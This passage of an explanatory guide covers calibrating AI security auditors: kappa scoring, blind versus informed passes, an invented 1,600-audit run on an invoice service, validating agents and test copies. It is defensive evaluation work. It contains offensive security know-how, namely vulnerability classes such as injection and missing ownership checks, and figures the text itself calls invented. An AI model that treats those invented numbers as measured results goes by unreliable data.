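- **Signed difference:** the auditor's level minus the agreed level. An average above zero means that the ratings tend to be too high. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an average of zero can still hide many errors.
- **Share within one level:** the share of ratings that are correct or off by a single level. The remaining ratings are the ones most likely to upset the order of repairs. In the bug bounty experiment by Feng and colleagues, between 5 and 42 percent of ratings were off by two levels or more, depending on the model and instructions.
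- **Weighted kappa:** how much closer the ratings are to the agreed levels than chance would make them, with larger errors counting for more.

The formula for weighted kappa is:

> κ = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E)

The sums run over every combination of an agreed level and an auditor's level. O is the number of cases with that combination, and E is the number expected if the auditor's ratings were shuffled at random among the cases. The weight w is the number of levels between the two ratings. Some researchers square it, which gives large errors more weight, so a published kappa should be reported with its weights. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

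Kappa also needs a confidence interval. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of risks with a ranking based on incidents. Kappa was 0.20 on only 17 items, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could have been due to chance.

The same measure can show whether the people agree with each other. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study about web attacks, pairs of experts had a weighted kappa of only 0.22 to 0.41 on their first total scores, and 0.93 to 0.97 after they calibrated their scoring. The experts had worked through their disputes by then, so the second range doesn't measure independent agreement. A better test is to have someone who missed the discussion rate the same cases. A fourth expert did this in the study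 and agreed well with the result (0.85 on a related measure).

### Comparing the blind and informed passes

The auditor should examine each case several times in both passes, because its findings and ratings can vary between runs. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the same prompt produced different numbers of issues and different severity rankings.

For the invoice service, the comparison might turn up these four changes:

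| Finding | Blind pass | Informed pass | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: injection in the customer interface | 5 of 5 runs, Critical | 5 of 5 runs, High | Does the attack need a customer account, and who can get one? |
| B: extra command in the administrators' tool | 4 of 5 runs, High | No runs | Can anyone but an administrator influence the file name? |
| C: no ownership check on invoices | 4 of 5 runs, Medium | 1 of 5 runs, Low | Does the gateway check ownership? |
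| New: the search page shows other customers' invoice numbers | No runs | 3 of 5 runs, Low | Does the code do this, and does the policy forbid it? |

B disappears from the auditor's results and C nearly does, each because of a sentence in the documents. The results for B and C look much the same even though the sentence about B is true and the one about C is false, so someone has to read the code that each sentence describes.

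Graders should credit a finding only if it identifies the right cause. Yang and colleagues found that in 68 percent of misses, the auditor had reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. Matching by file would have counted all of these as detections. It would also have credited the auditor on about three in four of the repaired versions, which no longer had the flaw.

A model can do most of this matching if people check a sample. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings. On the other two, the judge gave no credit where the annotators would have.

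None of this shows whether an auditor that chooses its own targets would have looked in the right place. For that, the team needs the detection rate for seeded flaws inside and outside the stated scope. Suppose it puts six flaws into components that the scope definition covers and six into the import job, which it leaves out, and then has the auditor search the whole system five times with the definition and five times without:

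| | Seeded flaws found inside the scope | Seeded flaws found outside it |
|---|---|---|
| No scope definition | 16 of 30 (53%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| With the scope definition | 20 of 30 (67%) | 0 of 30 |

The definition gains four detections and loses fourteen. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an attacker can reach from the import job.

A log of the files the auditor opened helps explain why it missed vulnerabilities. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents an auditor for missing permission checks in web applications, traces 11 missed vulnerabilities this way. In three cases, the relevant code never reached an agent. In the other eight, an agent read the code but didn't report the flaw, so a wider scope could not have helped.

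### A calibration run with 1,600 audits

The invoice company collects 40 flawed cases and the repaired version of each. Eight of the flaws are missing ownership checks like C, in functions such as the PDF export. Ten of the pairs also contain behaviour the company has decided not to treat as a vulnerability, such as B.

The auditor examines all 80 cases under four conditions, five times each, which makes 80 × 4 × 5 = 1,600 audits:

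- no context
- irrelevant text of the same length as the threat model
- the threat model
- the threat model and the architecture document

The architecture document contains a false claim that the gateway checks ownership, but nobody at the company knows it is false. Because the claim concerns ownership, the team decides before the run to count the eight ownership flaws separately. The auditor can open the gateway's code in every condition.

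The rating measures cover the 30 flaws that the auditor found at least once in every condition. For each flaw, the team takes the median of the auditor's ratings and rounds it up if it falls between two levels. These are the invented results:

| Measure | No context | Irrelevant text | Threat model | Threat model and architecture document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws detected | 136 of 200 (68%) | 134 of 200 (67%) | 144 of 200 (72%) | 138 of 200 (69%) |
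| Ownership flaws detected | 24 of 40 (60%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Other flaws detected | 112 of 160 (70%) | 111 of 160 (69%) | 116 of 160 (73%) | 132 of 160 (83%) |
| Repaired cases wrongly flagged | 64 of 200 (32%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |
| Average signed difference | +0.67 | +0.63 | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| Ratings within one level | 87% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
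| Weighted kappa | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The kappa for the condition without context comes from this comparison of ratings:

| Agreed level | Auditor: Low | Auditor: Medium | Auditor: High | Auditor: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (6 flaws) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium (12 flaws) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| High (9 flaws) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Critical (3 flaws) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The auditor is off by one level in 14 cases and by two levels in 4, a total of 22 levels. Shuffling its ratings at random would give a total of 33 on average:

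> κ = 1 − 22 / 33 ≈ 0.33

The auditor looks much better when measured by the share of its ratings within one level than by kappa. But rating every flaw Medium would put 90 percent of ratings within one level on these cases, with a kappa of 0.

The threat model halves the false positive rate and removes nearly all of the upward error in the ratings, while the irrelevant text changes very little. With the threat model, the auditor also gets better at telling flawed code from repaired code, with d' rising from 0.94 to 1.62.

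When the architecture document is added, detection of ownership flaws falls from 70 to 15 percent, and it falls for all eight of them. If the document had no effect on these flaws, all eight would move in the same direction less than 1 percent of the time (p = 2 / 2^8 ≈ 0.008). The average hides this loss because the document helps the auditor find other flaws. Overall detection is still slightly better than without any context, d' remains at 1.62, and the false positive rate and kappa are the best of the four conditions.

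The signed difference is now slightly negative because the auditor underrates four of the five ownership flaws it still finds at least once. It rates them Low instead of the agreed Medium, and reports them as a missing second layer of defence.

### The decision that follows

The team keeps the threat model and withholds the architecture document for now. In 22 of the 34 runs that missed an ownership flaw, the auditor cited the gateway's check as the reason in its notes. An engineer reads the gateway's code, finds that it checks only the login, and corrects the document to say so.

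The team must also test the corrected document. It seeds eight new ownership flaws, because it has already studied the auditor's mistakes on the old ones. It also reruns the auditor with the threat model alone, so that both sets of results come from the same days. Suppose the auditor finds the new flaws in 28 of 40 runs with the threat model alone and in 29 of 40 with both documents. If the corrected document still helps with the other flaws, the team can put it back.

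The team also searches earlier audits for findings that someone closed because of the gateway. Some may be real flaws that are still in production.

Even after the sentence is corrected, the auditor still misses more than a quarter of the ownership flaws. Auditors can assume protections exist even when no document describes them. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a permission check on a neighbouring function and did not verify that it covered the function in question.

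### Three ways to check a disputed finding

A team can have a validating agent, a working test or a person decide whether a dismissed or disputed finding is real:

| Method | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Validating agent | Reads every finding and looks for protections the auditor overlooked | May believe in a protection that does not exist |
| Working test | Shows that an attack succeeds in the test system | Cannot decide whether the policy allows the behaviour |
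| Human review | Can interpret the policy and ask the owners | Takes time, and reviewers often disagree |

Anthropic recommends giving the validating agent only the code and the finding or its proof of concept. If the validating agent can read the first agent's reasoning, it may simply agree. For a dispute about C, the team should also leave out the sentence about the gateway or have a separate call check that sentence first.

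*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) measured what such an agent adds. An AI agent attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web shop for security training, in 20 runs. In half of them, a second model reviewed each finding and ordinary software enforced its verdicts. Moutesidis pre-registered the study, fixing the design and the tests before the first run.

The median precision of the reported findings was 0.471 with the verifier stage and 0.353 without it (p = 0.0087), so even with the stage, more than half of the findings in a typical run were false. The ranges overlapped, since the worst run with the stage had a precision of 0.294 and the best run without it had 0.476.

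A second pre-registered study of 40 runs added another training application and measured the effects of the model and the software rules separately. The model's verdicts removed 29 findings in the runs that used it, while the rules for accepting findings removed none in any run. The full stage kept 76 of 81 true findings, or 93.8 percent. Moutesidis had required 95 percent confidence that the stage would keep at least 90 percent, but the data supported only 87.5 percent, so it failed the criterion. In one run the stage rejected a real account takeover because the system had blacked out the evidence that the verifier had to quote.

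Models from the same family as the attacking agent graded both studies, and the planned human check has not yet been done. This matters because an earlier version of the grading tool passed along only part of the evidence, which briefly made the full system look like the worst of those tested.

A validating agent wrongly dismisses some kinds of real flaws more often than others. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed scanner warnings about 1,411 real flaws and dismissed 314 (22 percent). It dismissed only about 1 percent of the database injections, which resemble flaw A. It did much worse on flaws that do not show up as a path from outside input to a dangerous operation, and it sometimes inferred protections that did not exist. A missing ownership check is hard to see for the same reason.

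A team should therefore have people review a random sample of the dismissed findings. If the agent dismisses 300 findings and reviewers find that 3 of the 60 sampled are real, the full set probably contains about 15 real flaws, though anything from 3 to 42 is plausible. The reviewers should not see the agent's verdicts. *ABSENTIA* used a blinded comparison on 73 findings, and its agent agreed with the human reviewer on 85 percent (an unweighted kappa of 0.70).

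A technical failure should never cause a finding to be dismissed. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the whole batch of findings if the model crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer.

Working tests give stronger evidence, but a test can trigger a different flaw from the one reported. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026) reports on an auditor for mobile phone networks. A checking agent reduced the auditor's false positives from 62 to 19 without losing any of the 15 known flaws the auditor had found. Requiring a working test reduced the false positives to 12. Those 12 remained because their tests had triggered another flaw earlier in the code instead of the one reported.

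A test can also reproduce behaviour that is not a vulnerability. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which examines software for AI agents, reproduced 22 suspicious behaviours and classified 20 of them as guarded and not vulnerable. *PROBE* (2026) does not allow its validating agent to confirm a finding merely because a test works, or to reject one merely because the agent could not build a test.

For most disputes, it makes sense to start with the validating agent and then try a test. People can focus on policy questions, serious findings that nobody could test, and the sample of dismissals.

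### How a test copy can mislead

A test's accuracy depends on how closely its copy of the system matches production. According to Anthropic's guide, leaving out a production defence such as the login gateway causes false alarms, and leaving out a component such as a database or message queue can hide bugs that exist in production.

An auditor can also report irrelevant flaws if it tests the wrong version of a library. One team in the guide investigated a vulnerability that did not affect its product. An engineer reading the agent's transcript noticed that it had downloaded an older version of a library than the one the product used. The team now pins all its libraries to the versions in production, so that the agents that find flaws and those that verify them test the same software.

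For flaw C, the copy needs the real gateway, the customer interface and at least two customers with invoices. The test logs in as one customer and requests an invoice that belongs to the other. If the invoice comes back, neither the gateway nor the customer interface checks ownership, even if the document describes such a check. A copy with only one customer's data could not reveal the flaw. Without the gateway, the test would return the invoice, but the team would not know whether the real gateway blocks the request.

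Testing in a copy of the system cannot confirm a rule in the production firewall, such as the one that protects the administrators' tool, so an engineer has to look at the firewall's settings or try to connect from outside. If an attack fails in the copy, the finding may still be real, because the agent may have written a bad test.

### When to calibrate again

A new model can miss flaws that the old one found, even if it is better overall. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, but missed four that the older model had found. A team that relies on the auditor for a particular kind of flaw should check the results for that kind separately.

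Changing the software around the model can also undo a calibration, even if the model stays the same. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 sol inside Codex Security instead of a general coding tool, it found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 found 7.7 points more inside Anthropic's published security pipeline, at about ten times the cost.

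A team that keeps its reference set can test each new model with little extra work. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) describes running Claude Mythos on human-reviewed cases that the company had already used to test 22 other configurations. The cases concern insecure direct object references, the same class of flaw as C.

The team needs to run a new informed pass whenever the system or its documents change. It can reuse the old blind pass only if the model, its settings and the code in the test cases are unchanged. If the company moves the ownership check from one component to another, it also has to update the documents and add new pairs of flawed and repaired code.

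The team should keep some cases out of routine use, or it will gradually fit its documents to the test cases. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had a model study the auditor's misses and rewrite the auditor's instructions, then tested the new instructions on the same 40 flaws. GPT-5.5 found 23 instead of 21, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each new incident can supply a fresh case if the team tests the auditor on it before adding it to the threat model.
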